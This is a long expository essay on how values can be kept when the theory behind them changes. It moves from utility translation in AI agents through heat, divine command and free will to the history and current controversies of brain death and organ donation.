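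Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a measure that does take account of value. They define the distance between a state *s* in one model and a state *s*′ in another as

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = max { |*R*₁(*s*, *a*) − *R*₂(*s*′, *a*)| + γ*W* },

where the maximum is over the possible actions *a*. The first term is the difference in immediate reward. *W* is the difference between the places where the action leads, measured by the same distance *d*, and the factor γ makes later differences count for less. Tao and colleagues proved that the most an agent can hope to earn from *s* differs by no more than *d* from the most it can hope to earn from *s*′. They also proved a limit on how much it can lose by following its old plan in the new model. De Blanc offered no such guarantee.

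But the agent in the corridor can't use this measure to find its new utilities, because it would already need to know the rewards in both models. If we set all the rewards to zero, every state is at distance zero from every other, so the distances give no basis for matching states. Unlike de Blanc's measure, which ignores value, this one counts differences in structure only where they affect reward.

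The agent could still use the distance to check a translation it already has, though the check can be too strict. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at the right end, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying there forever is worth 10 in both models, yet the old and new right ends are about 2.5 apart. They differ because the distance also accounts for an agent that walks to the left end and back, which would return a step sooner in the shorter corridor.

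### Goals that don't depend on a list of states

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped others would find better ones. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and for large models the computation is impractical. He also assumed that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. This is a serious restriction, because the agent uses them to match everything else between its old model and its new one. They are the planks it stands on while it replaces the rest of the boat. If its sensors changed along with its model, it would have no shared observations to compare. Tao and colleagues have since relaxed part of this restriction for their own measure, which they extended to models with different actions in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

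Another reader in the early discussion thought that choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for algorithms was "highly premature". Some researchers have instead tried to state goals without depending on one model's list of states. Bill Hibbard suggested in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a goal could include a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent would match to something in whatever model it learns. This fails if nothing in the model fits the description. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two environments can have different states, but the reward in each is a weighted sum of outcomes, with the same weights in both. An agent that valued the outcome "one step from the left end" could keep that value in a corridor of any length. However, its programmers would have to specify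 that outcome from the start, and the utilities 0, 1, 0, 0 don't contain that information.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider how to translate a person's values into an AI system's concepts. They begin with a practical problem. People who watched a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it by mistake. Lang and Forré assume that a person judges events by certain features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and gives each feature a weight. Suppose the list *h* of her features can be calculated from the list *f* of the system's features as *h* = *Mf*, where *M* is a table of numbers. If her weights are *w*, then

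*w* · *h* = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *f*,

so *M*ᵀ*w* gives the weights that express her values in the system's terms. This is the same operation as in the corridor, where φ leads from new cells to old ones and the agent uses it to carry its utilities the other way. Lang and Forré have only a preliminary proposal for finding such a translation in practice.

### When a translation must exist

There may be no good translation to find. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a problem that Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem in *Natural Latents* and ask when someone can be certain that a concept in her model can be expressed in another.

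Suppose Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a hidden quantity that fully explains the connection between those parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's quantity is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if she could work it out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets this condition. Distant portions of the gas are related only through the temperature, and measuring either portion reveals it.

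If Alice can work out her quantity from either part alone, the two parts share that information. Bob's quantity must contain all the information they share, including Alice's quantity, or it would not fully explain their connection. The converse holds because Bob could use a complete description of either part as his hidden quantity. Alice can therefore be sure of recovering her quantity from his, whatever he chooses, only if she can recover it from each part alone.

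An agent that has to control the temperature of a room can therefore keep its goal after it gives up classical atoms, as long as both models predict the same things about two portions of the air and the new model explains the connection between them. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that quantities like this do not always exist. Many things people value may not qualify, such as a private thought that leaves no trace anyone else could find.

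Sam Eisenstat has a related theory for whole systems of concepts, which Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025). Demski imagines clerks at an information desk who must fetch every notebook that bears on a visitor's questions. To carry as little as possible, they should put material that several answers share into a separate notebook. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the answers to the same questions almost perfectly, their notebooks will roughly correspond. But a nearly perfect arrangement isn't always possible, and the theory doesn't account for the computation required. It also assumes that both people need to answer the same questions, but an agent with a new physics may also have new questions.

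Even an agent that can find temperature in its new model may not know whether temperature was what mattered. Its programmers may have chosen temperature only because they believed it would keep the people in the room comfortable.

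## When the theory behind a value is false: heat, divine command and blame

Unlike the agent in the corridor, which had a utility function but no reasons behind it, people usually have both a feeling about what they value and a theory of what it is. A discovery can refute the theory without weakening the feeling. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who treasure warmth. They want the world to be warm, not just to believe that it is, in the same way that we want our friends to really be happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and these people feel nothing when they picture particles bumping into each other.

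They could despair, and conclude that the universe contains no warmth and that the warmth they feel in hot water is an illusion. Yudkowsky thinks this would be silly. People who learn that a sock consists of threads still believe they are wearing socks. His rule is that when one thing turns out to consist of another, people should by default feel about the second as they felt about the first. If thinking of particles doesn't stir the feelings they had about heat, they can make a habit of imagining warmth at the same time, and they will then go on preferring summer to winter.

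The people who despair have made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. Physicists have shown that heat is moving particles. When people go on to say that there is really no such thing as heat, they are also assuming that heat is worth caring about only if it is one of the basic ingredients of the universe, and no experiment supports that assumption.

Yudkowsky wants to reduce the tension between feelings and reality "with a minimum of added fuss and complexity", which combines Quine's maxim with a preference for simplicity. He suggests finding the right repair by imagining that you had always known the facts and that nobody had told you to be upset about them. Children who learn early that heat is motion still grow up enjoying warm rooms. But a different childhood can change more than one belief. If a woman who has just learned what happens in slaughterhouses had always known, she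 might have become a vegetarian or become hardened to it, and it isn't obvious which of these responses should guide her now.

The default can also need adjusting. If the people had valued both fireplaces and chilli peppers for their heat, and then learned that the two have little in common physically, by default they would now value two different things. But they might reasonably decide that they had only ever cared about fireplaces.

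Yudkowsky admits that a person could resolve the conflict between her feelings and her physics in two equally consistent ways. She could come to care about moving particles as she once cared about warmth, or she could stop caring about warmth. Neither future self would want to become the other, so a desire for consistency gives her no reason to choose either. Yudkowsky appeals instead to what she finds sensible while she is still confused, and he expects that she would rather not end up valuing nothing. He acknowledges that this looks circular, because "should" is one of the ideas that may need rescuing, but replies that his position is at least self-consistent. That can't count in its favour if giving up is self-consistent too. He is left with the appeal to her existing feelings, which already favours keeping her current values.

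### Going back before the theory

Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was caloric, an invisible fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believed this and concluded that caloric made warmth good. When she learns that caloric does not exist, she could preserve as much of her theory as possible by finding the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity, and treasuring that. Or she could go back to the feeling she had before she heard of caloric and attach it to the motion of particles.

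The same choice faces someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wills and then loses her faith. She may despair, look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that instead, or return to the moral feelings she had before she adopted the theory and work out what they imply in a world without God. Yudkowsky thinks all three responses are consistent, but he expects a confused person to find the last most appealing.

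Suppose this woman gives to the poor and never works on Saturdays because she believes God commands both. If she transfers God's authority to the elders of her congregation, she can keep her theory almost word for word, along with both rules. But if the elders ever turn against the poor, she will have to follow them. If she goes back to relying on her feelings, she will probably still give to the poor, because she pitied them before anyone told her to. She may start working on Saturdays, unless she finds that she always loved the quiet. She could also keep both habits and stop asking what makes them good.

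The first repair changes her theory least, the second changes her feelings least, and the third changes her conduct least. The maxim of minimal mutilation can't help her choose a repair until she decides whether she most wants to preserve her theory, her feelings or her conduct. Yudkowsky compares the first two repairs, and thinks she would have to stretch the theory of divine command much further than her feelings to do without God. But he has no common measure for the two kinds of stretching, and his main reason for going back is that the theory depended on a factual mistake, not that the change is smaller.

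By another measure, she has hardly changed anything. The blogger Wei Dai argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that losing one's faith is at most a mild ontological crisis, because it removes only the gods from a world of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter. One reader pointed out that if a believer had always put avoiding God's displeasure before everything else, her other preferences would rarely have decided anything, and after losing her faith she would have to rely on them for every choice.

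It isn't always possible to go back. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the feeling that whatever their all-knowing Hive Queen commands is right. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might accept commands from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows more. (He thinks they would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.)

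Rebuilding a theory from the feelings behind it isn't always desirable either. Alice, another of his characters, believes that property should change hands only with the owner's consent. She then realises that property consists of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air, which is public property. She never based her theory on a mistake about atoms, so she can keep all of it. She owns whatever carbon is in her body at the time and doesn't worry about the rest. If she tried to build a new theory from her childhood feelings about ownership, she would change far more, for no obvious reason.

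### Which theories to keep

Yudkowsky raises this question about a superintelligent adviser that must work out what someone would want if she knew more. The adviser could keep her moral theories unless keeping them required an enormous stretch, distrust any that she reached by fragile reasoning, or ignore them all and start from her feelings. He gives arguments on both sides.

In favour of keeping theories, he argues that most of what seemed right to Alice before the repair should still seem right to her afterwards. She would also not feel helped by an adviser that threw away a cherished principle containing no factual error. Some of the values we are proudest of are also theories. For example, no baby is born believing that all thinking beings should have rights. People may have arrived at that belief through false ones, such as that God created all human souls equal, so an adviser that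 discarded everything with a mistake in its history might discard this belief too.

His argument against keeping them is that people are very bad at constructing moral theories. He thinks the great majority of current moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, often because people choose principles that make their own side look good. An adviser that tried to respect all these theories might never reach a coherent answer.

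The argument about rights seems to conflict with what he says about divine command, since both theories may owe something to a false belief about God. But a mistake in a theory's history is different from one in its content. Someone who stops believing in God can still support equal rights by pointing out that other people suffer and make plans as she does, but she can't support the claim that goodness is what God wills, because that claim mentions God. So it is reasonable to ask what support a theory has now, as well as how people came to believe it.

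Yudkowsky also thinks the answer may depend on results that nobody can yet predict. Starting from bare feelings might produce selfish and rather angry people, while keeping the theories might produce a muddle in which various people were going to hell. He considers letting one person look at the outcome and say whether it is horrifying, but he raises the good objection that an ancient Greek might have recoiled at how little we think of a glorious death in battle.

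### Losing values one at a time

A person who gives up a value whenever the theory behind it proves false may eventually have none left. Wei Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, criticises an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued from quantum mechanics that it makes no sense to care whether you will consist of the same particles tomorrow. Wei Dai thinks people value both physical and psychological continuity. They are reluctant to step into a teleporter that destroys them and builds a copy elsewhere, and they would not let anyone gradually change them into someone with a very different mind. If we stop caring about physical continuity because it doesn't exist in fundamental physics, we should also stop caring about pain and happiness, which don't exist there either.

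Few people would accept that conclusion if they met it all at once. But someone who applies the argument only to the value under discussion may lose her values one by one without deciding to become a nihilist, because each loss looks like a minor correction, as each pill did to Gandhi. Wei Dai therefore recommends keeping all our values, even those that are only apparent, until we understand how to handle such discoveries in general. Someone who discards a value by mistake and lives without it for long enough may never get it back.

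Yudkowsky replied that he still cared about continuity but now looked for it in patterns and chains of causes instead of particles. Wei Dai answered that people may value several kinds of continuity, so relocating one of them could still lose something. Another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, thought that selective nihilism could be consistent. Pain may consist of physical processes, as heat does, while some talk of physical continuity may refer to nothing, like talk of caloric. Wei Dai objected that Yudkowsky had gone straight from "it isn't sameness of particles" to "stop caring about it", without checking whether physical continuity might be something else.

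McAllister's distinction is right, and I think most readers of the heat example would agree, but it is easier to state than to apply.

To show that the object of a value doesn't exist, someone has to rule out every other description of it, and she may not have thought of the right one yet.

Wei Dai was not confident that values would survive the search. His earlier post describes a robot that collects spare change. A prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal is defined in terms of coins, which its new model doesn't include. Our own models evolved haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate our values either. He thought other writers dismissed nihilism too quickly.

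The drawback of his advice to wait is that people go on acting on the values they keep, some of which hurt others. For example, a judge who suspects that nobody deserves to be punished still has to sentence people in the meantime.

### Blame without free will

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Many people think a wrongdoer deserves blame only if he could have done otherwise, and they may conclude that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. Yudkowsky lists moral responsibility among the values he would rescue, but philosophers disagree about how much of it to save.

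The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), would leave the practice of blame alone. He began with what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. We stop resenting a man who trod on our foot when we learn that someone pushed him. We don't resent small children or people with severe delusions in the usual way, but try to manage or treat them instead. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone was pushed or is deluded, so it gives us neither of these ordinary excuses.

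The Open University's course material on the essay gives two further reasons. Strawson thought that we can't question the whole framework of these attitudes, because we need it to raise any questions. He also thought that if we could question it, we would be choosing between two kinds of life and would have to weigh the gains and losses, so determinism would not settle the matter. In a later book he described a natural commitment to a "whole web or structure" of attitudes and judgements. McKenna and Russell quote this passage at the start of their introduction to *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*.

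Commentators still disagree about how the argument works. McGeer (2014) finds three strands in it that support each other: respect for natural human attitudes, attention to everyday practice, and concern for consequences. Pamela Hieronymi notes in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* that some readers take Strawson to mean we are psychologically unable to give up these attitudes. Others take him to mean we can't judge a whole practice using ideas the practice itself supplies. She doubts both readings because neither would lead us to expect Strawson to accuse his opponents of contradicting themselves, as he does twice.

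On either of the usual readings, the argument protects the web as a whole but not each part of it. Neurath's sailors can't take the whole ship apart, but they can replace any plank. Similarly, a person who can't stop feeling resentment altogether may be able to stop supporting prison sentences whose only purpose is to make people suffer.

Shaun Nichols, an American philosopher, also defends the practice. In *After incompatibilism* (2007) he recalls that he had called himself a nihilist about responsibility for two decades before he realized that he had never treated his friends that way. He allows that people's ordinary theory of choice may be false, but argues that we should keep moral anger because of what we would lose without it. Anger at cheats, for example, helps keep other people honest, and sadness would be a weak substitute. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bound*,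 a review of his later book, Nichols thinks that the intuition that determinism rules out responsibility is widespread but has limited and isolated roots. If so, people could give it up without disturbing much else. The reviewer expects believers in undetermined free will to be dissatisfied, because Nichols explains where their intuition comes from but offers no direct objection to their view.

An experiment by Nichols and Knobe suggests that theory and feeling conflict in the case of blame. They described a universe in which earlier events completely determine every choice. When they asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. Other participants read about a man in that universe who burned down his house with his wife and three children inside, and 72 per cent held him fully responsible. Someone who returned to the feeling,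 as Yudkowsky recommends for divine command, would therefore go on blaming people. But she would have to assume that anger helped the participants judge correctly, when it may only have distorted their judgement.

Manuel Vargas proposes to revise the concept of responsibility and keep most of the practice. He agrees that the ordinary concept includes a power of choice that we probably don't have, but he thinks we can remove that part, much as chemists kept the concept of water after they learned it was not an element. On his account, someone is responsible if he can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and blame is justified if the practice makes people better at this over time. We would therefore still blame most of the people we blame now, but would have to give up any form of blame that only made them worse.

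Derk Pereboom goes further and gives up deserved blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that sceptics like him reject "basic desert", the idea that a wrongdoer deserves blame simply because of what he did, whether or not blaming him does any good. They also reject what depends on basic desert, including retributive punishment and resentment.

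Pereboom's best-known argument has four steps. In it, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts on his own desires and can respond to moral reasons.

1. Neuroscientists control what happens in his brain from moment to moment.
2. They programmed him at the start of his life and have left him alone since.
3. Nobody programmed him, but his community brought him up so strictly that it determined his character.
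4. He is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve blame in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next matters. These premises imply that Plum does not deserve blame in the fourth case either. An opponent can look for a difference that matters, or start from the conviction that the ordinary Plum of the fourth case is to blame and work backwards to the conclusion that he is to blame even in the first, where scientists manipulate his brain. This is the position of the woman in White's example, who had to give up either a premise or her feeling about the conclusion.

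Pereboom would keep much of our moral practice. Killing Ms White was still wrong, and we may still tell Plum so and ask him to change. We may also lock him up to protect others, as we may quarantine someone with a dangerous disease even though they have done nothing to deserve being confined. We could feel sorrow instead of resentment, and Pereboom thinks love would survive.

| Philosopher | What he would disturb | What he would keep | Standard |
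|---|---|---|---|
| Strawson | the idea that blame needs a justification from outside the practice | resentment, gratitude, blame and the usual excuses | we can't step outside the framework; otherwise, gains and losses to human life |
| Nichols | the theory that responsible choices are undetermined | moral anger and blame | what we would lose by giving them up |
| Vargas | the concept of responsibility, and forms of blame that do no good | most blame and praise | whether the practice makes people better at acting on moral reasons |
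| Pereboom | basic desert, resentment and retributive punishment | right and wrong, protection, moral criticism, love | whether anyone has the control that deserving blame requires |

Strawson changes our conduct least, but Pereboom could say that his view changes our principles least. Most of us already think it unfair to make people suffer for what was beyond their control. Pereboom keeps that principle and applies it more widely, while Vargas has to say that it never meant quite what we thought. As with divine command, the size of the change doesn't settle the dispute, because each of them counts changes to something different.

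### What happens when people doubt free will

Nichols, Vargas and Strawson (in his second argument) all appeal to what we would gain or lose, and psychologists have tried to measure this. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some students a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and gave others a neutral passage. The students then did arithmetic on a computer. They were told that a fault would make it show the answers unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the argument against free will cheated more, by about 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect. Other researchers reported that people who doubted free will became more aggressive and less helpful, and some writers argued that the public should be shielded from such doubts.

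Many attempts to repeat these results failed. In one replication, 621 people received either the materials from an earlier failed attempt or an improved version with easier arguments, and the improvements made no difference. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the average effects of arguments against free will, in standard deviations. The last column gives the effects after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger ones.

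| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95 per cent interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The arguments weakened people's belief in free will a little, but there is no good evidence that they changed anyone's behaviour. The effect on antisocial behaviour came mostly from small studies. The effect size was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, although that difference could be due to chance. The effect was no larger in experiments that were shown to have changed people's beliefs. The corrected estimates of zero are less precise than they look, because Genschow and colleagues entered a zero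 whenever the correction reversed the direction of an effect. They warn that the corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment rest on very few studies, and they also found no clear evidence that the effects are absent.

Surveys do find a connection with punishment. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much someone deserved punishment for each of ten minor wrongs, such as keeping the extra change from a car-park attendant or denting a parked car and driving off. Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.11 points higher, after allowing for age, gender, religion and politics. A country's average belief in free will did not predict its support for the death penalty, but there were data for only 38 countries.

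The survey can't show that belief in free will makes people harsher. People who are already inclined to punish may believe in free will because it justifies punishing. But even if the belief does make people harsher, the experiments would have missed it. They shifted belief by about 0.29 standard deviations, which on the survey's figures would lower the ratings by only about 0.03 points out of 7. Researchers would need tens of thousands of participants to detect a difference that small.

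Walton and colleagues also describe experimental results that Pereboom would welcome. When people doubted free will, they gave less support to punishment meant to make wrongdoers suffer, but not necessarily less to punishment meant to deter. In the team's own earlier work, people became more forgiving and felt less hatred, without necessarily holding anyone less accountable. If these results hold up, people can give up some of their desire for retribution and keep the rest of the practice. An average over different kinds of punishment, like the one in the table, might fail to show such a change.

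If little of what people do depends on their belief in free will, giving it up would be a small revision on Carlson's account, which both Nichols and Pereboom could welcome. But the experiments tested only a slight doubt that lasted a few hours at most. When researchers measured belief after another task instead of immediately, the effect on belief was 0.21 rather than 0.38. Strawson was asking about people who permanently stopped believing in responsibility and raised their children accordingly.

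It is also hard to weaken this belief on its own. In experiments that used one common questionnaire, the arguments against free will reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind or soul is separate from the body, by 0.29 standard deviations, at least as much as they reduced belief in free will. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* revisits one of the original findings about helpfulness and finds that helpfulness is linked more strongly to belief in dualism than to belief in free will. If someone becomes less helpful after reading Crick, the reason may therefore be that she has lost her belief in the soul. Persuading her only that nobody deserves to suffer might not have the same effect.

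## Brain death: keeping a moral rule by redefining a fact

Vargas would keep most of the practice of blame by revising the concept of responsibility. Doctors and lawmakers have similarly revised the concept of death to keep the dead donor rule, which forbids surgeons from causing a patient's death by taking organs. Anyone who gives a heart must therefore already be dead.

Two medical advances made the rule hard to follow. Robert Truog, a bioethicist and intensive-care doctor, describes them in Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018). In the 1950s, mechanical ventilators began to keep patients alive after brain injuries that would once have stopped their breathing. Then in 1967 Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town, and people asked whether such donors were dead when surgeons took their hearts. Organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing,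 so the best donor is someone whose heart is still beating. Three claims were now in conflict:

1. It is wrong to cause a patient's death by taking organs.
2. A patient whose heart is beating is alive.
3. It can be right to take a beating heart from a patient whose brain has completely failed.

Anyone who accepts the first two claims has to reject the third. The woman in White's example could keep her moral feeling by denying a factual premise, and most doctors and legislators did the same by giving up the second claim.

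### From the Harvard committee to a uniform law

In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, gives two reasons: patients with irreversibly damaged brains were a burden to themselves, their families and hospitals short of beds, and the old criteria "can lead to controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation".

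Under the committee's tests, the patient had to be completely unresponsive, with no reflexes, and make no effort to breathe when doctors turned off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They were then to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator permanently. Otherwise, the committee explained, they would be turning it off on someone who was still alive under existing law.

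One of the first uses of the new definition of death was to protect surgeons from a lawsuit by a donor's family. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes the case. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had arrived at the hospital about twenty hours earlier with a brain haemorrhage. His family had not consented, and they sued. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain.

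In 1970, Kansas passed the first law to recognise brain death, at the request of a university transplant programme. The law gave two separate definitions of death and mentioned transplants. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar, and Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, objected that this suggested donors could be dead by a different standard from everyone else. Their model law left transplants out and applied to everybody.

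The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980 did the same. Under it, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Its drafters deliberately did not explain how the two criteria were related, because they wanted a law that every state could accept. Thirty-seven states now use the Act, and the rest have similar rules. But the neurologist James Bernat wanted the law to take a position, and in 1982 he and two colleagues proposed that all death is death of the brain and that a stopped heart is only the usual evidence for it.

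### Bodies that kept going

Bernat also argued on biological grounds that the brain coordinates the body's functions, so that without it they fail and the heart stops within days. Truog thinks this was probably true in 1981 but is false now. With modern intensive care, some patients' bodies survive for years after a diagnosis of brain death.

The best-known case is Jahi McMath, whom doctors in California declared dead in 2013, when she was thirteen. Her family disagreed and moved her to New Jersey, the only state, according to NEJM Clinician, where doctors may have a legal duty to continue support after such a declaration. She grew, went through puberty, and died of liver failure in 2018. Other patients with the diagnosis have carried pregnancies for weeks or months.

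The tests for brain death also don't match the law. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, helps control body temperature and releases hormones that regulate salt and water. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* points out that the standard examination does not assess it. In some patients it keeps working after they have met every clinical criterion for brain death. These patients have not lost all functions of the entire brain, so they are alive under the wording of the Act.

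Doctors could add a test for the hypothalamus, or legislators could stop requiring the loss of all brain functions. The Uniform Law Commission, the body behind the 1980 Act, began work on a revision in 2020. One option in its 2023 draft required only permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. In a joint submission, an American Catholic bioethics centre and the US Catholic bishops objected that this was "partial brain death" (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). Ariane Lewis, a neurologist at NYU Langone, studied the views of 41 organisations and found that most of the medical ones wanted the law to match the tests. But in *New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death* (2023), the American College of Physicians asks for a clarification and otherwise supports the existing Act.

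The Commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023. In an email that Heartland Daily News quotes, the committee's leaders said they would continue to hope that "mid-level principles will become apparent".

Doctors revised their own rules without waiting. In October 2023 four medical societies issued a joint guideline, announced in the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023). According to MDedge, it requires one examination for adults and two for children, with breathing tests 12 hours apart. The Act allows such changes because it leaves the choice of tests to "accepted medical standards". *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* argues that defenders of current practice confuse the legal criterion with the tests for it. Doctors may choose how to test whether all brain function has gone, but their choice doesn't determine whether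 it has. The title of the Indiana medical association's 2026 notice endorsing the guideline, *New definition of brain death adopted*, shows how easy the confusion is to fall into.

### Restarting the circulation

Most people die when their hearts stop, and by then their organs are often damaged. Normothermic regional perfusion is meant to prevent this. Minutes after doctors declare a donor dead, surgeons block the arteries to the head so that no blood reaches the brain, then pump warm, oxygenated blood through the organs. If they also pump it through the chest, the heart starts beating again inside the donor's body.

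The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross says in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that this means taking organs from people "who are no longer dead". They were dead because their circulation had stopped, and the surgeons have restarted it.

Defenders reply that only the brain matters. They also distinguish irreversible from permanent loss of function, as *cDCDD and Heart Procurement* explains. A loss is irreversible if no treatment could restore the function, and permanent if the function will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, from a European transplantation conference, defines death as the permanent absence of brain function. On that definition, a donor whose brain gets no blood stays dead when the heart restarts. Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic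 regional perfusion*, concludes that the procedure is morally required wherever hospitals can afford it and have the equipment.

But a few minutes after the heart stops, some of the brain might still recover if blood returned to it. The clamps help prevent this, so the surgeons are partly responsible for the permanence that entitles them to operate. Defenders can answer that the family and doctors had already decided not to resuscitate the patient, and that clamping only carries out that decision. This answer is reasonable, but it makes death depend partly on what other people intend.

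The clamps can also fail. In November 2025 the network that runs the American transplant system warned its members of verified cases in which blood had reached the brain, which OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) describes as extremely rare. On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, to take effect on 6 December. It requires surgeons to cut the arteries as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away. It also advises against drugs that paralyse the donor. HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* had explained that an attempt to breathe would be a sign that the brain was receiving blood, and a paralysed donor can't make one. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who reported some of the cases, told NPR that the policy adds little, and critics say that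 most surgeons already do both. Britain stopped using the chest version in 2020 on ethical grounds, according to *Heart Transplantation and Donation After Circulatory Death in Children*, while Spain and the United States continue.

Three American doctors, Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith, proposed a simpler solution in the New York Times in July 2025. They would widen the definition of brain death to include irreversibly comatose patients on life support. They expected this to end the debate about restarting the circulation, and wrote that "we would have more organs available for transplantation". The lawyer Wesley J. Smith (2025) quotes the passage with disapproval in *Killing for Organs Pushed in the New York Times*.

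### Three ways to remove the conflict

Each of the three conflicting claims has its opponents, and each way out disturbs something different.

| Response | The dead donor rule | Who counts as dead | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine death by the brain | keeps its wording | more patients than before 1968 | continue |
| Stop counting these patients as dead | stays as it was | the older standard returns | most would stop |
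| Allow donation before death, with consent | gains a large exception | the older standard returns | continue, and could increase |

The second response goes back at least to 1979, when Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued that a brain can stop working without being destroyed, so doctors should regard all comatose patients as living. The presidential commission that recommended the 1980 Act replied that nobody had ever required the heart to be destroyed before declaring a death. A stronger argument for Byrne's conclusion is that bodies like Jahi McMath's grow and fight infection, which corpses do not. But accepting that conclusion would do great harm. The Faculty Lounge's *Donor Organs Are Too Rare. We Need a New Definition of Death* (2025), an extract from the New York Times essay, notes that most donor organs come from patients with brain death. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for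 a transplant, and about 12 die every day because there are too few organs.

Truog and the bioethicist Franklin Miller prefer the third response. They argue that doctors already cause deaths when they withdraw ventilators from living patients, and that this is permissible if the patient or family has decided to stop treatment. If the patient or family has also consented to donation, they argue, taking the organs before withdrawing the ventilator does the patient no further wrong. Truog doesn't believe that brain-dead patients are biologically dead, but he still thinks brain death is a reasonable place for the law to draw a line, because these patients will never regain consciousness.

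Opponents of this response worry mostly about trust. The surgeon Francis Delmonico, in Harvard Medicine (2016), puts trust ahead of expediency, and *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* rejects Truog's proposal for the same reason. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* adds that doctors are sometimes wrong about who is going to die. That is a serious objection to taking organs from patients who might have recovered, but a much weaker one to taking them from patients with brain death.

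### The case that the definition tracks something real

Before ventilators, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of each other. Nobody had to decide which of them mattered, just as the agent in the corridor never had to decide why it valued the second cell. Once there were ventilators, people had to choose, and defenders of brain death think there are good reasons to choose the brain. A patient can be awake and talking while a machine pumps her blood. But if a pump kept a headless body warm and its kidneys working, hardly anyone would say the person was still alive.

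The loss is also final. Truog says that no correctly diagnosed patient has ever recovered any neurological function. One neurologist thought McMath later showed signs of consciousness, but others did not confirm this. Even the critical survey *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* finds only one case, and possibly a second in McMath's, where a patient may plausibly have regained minimal sentience.

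If this argument is right, the Harvard committee corrected a mistake about death, much as physicists corrected a mistake about heat. But the example of the headless body doesn't settle which brain functions matter. It fits Bernat's view and, equally well, the philosopher Robert Veatch's view that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the body still breathes. The example also doesn't explain why a working hypothalamus should make any difference.

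### What makes a repair ad hoc

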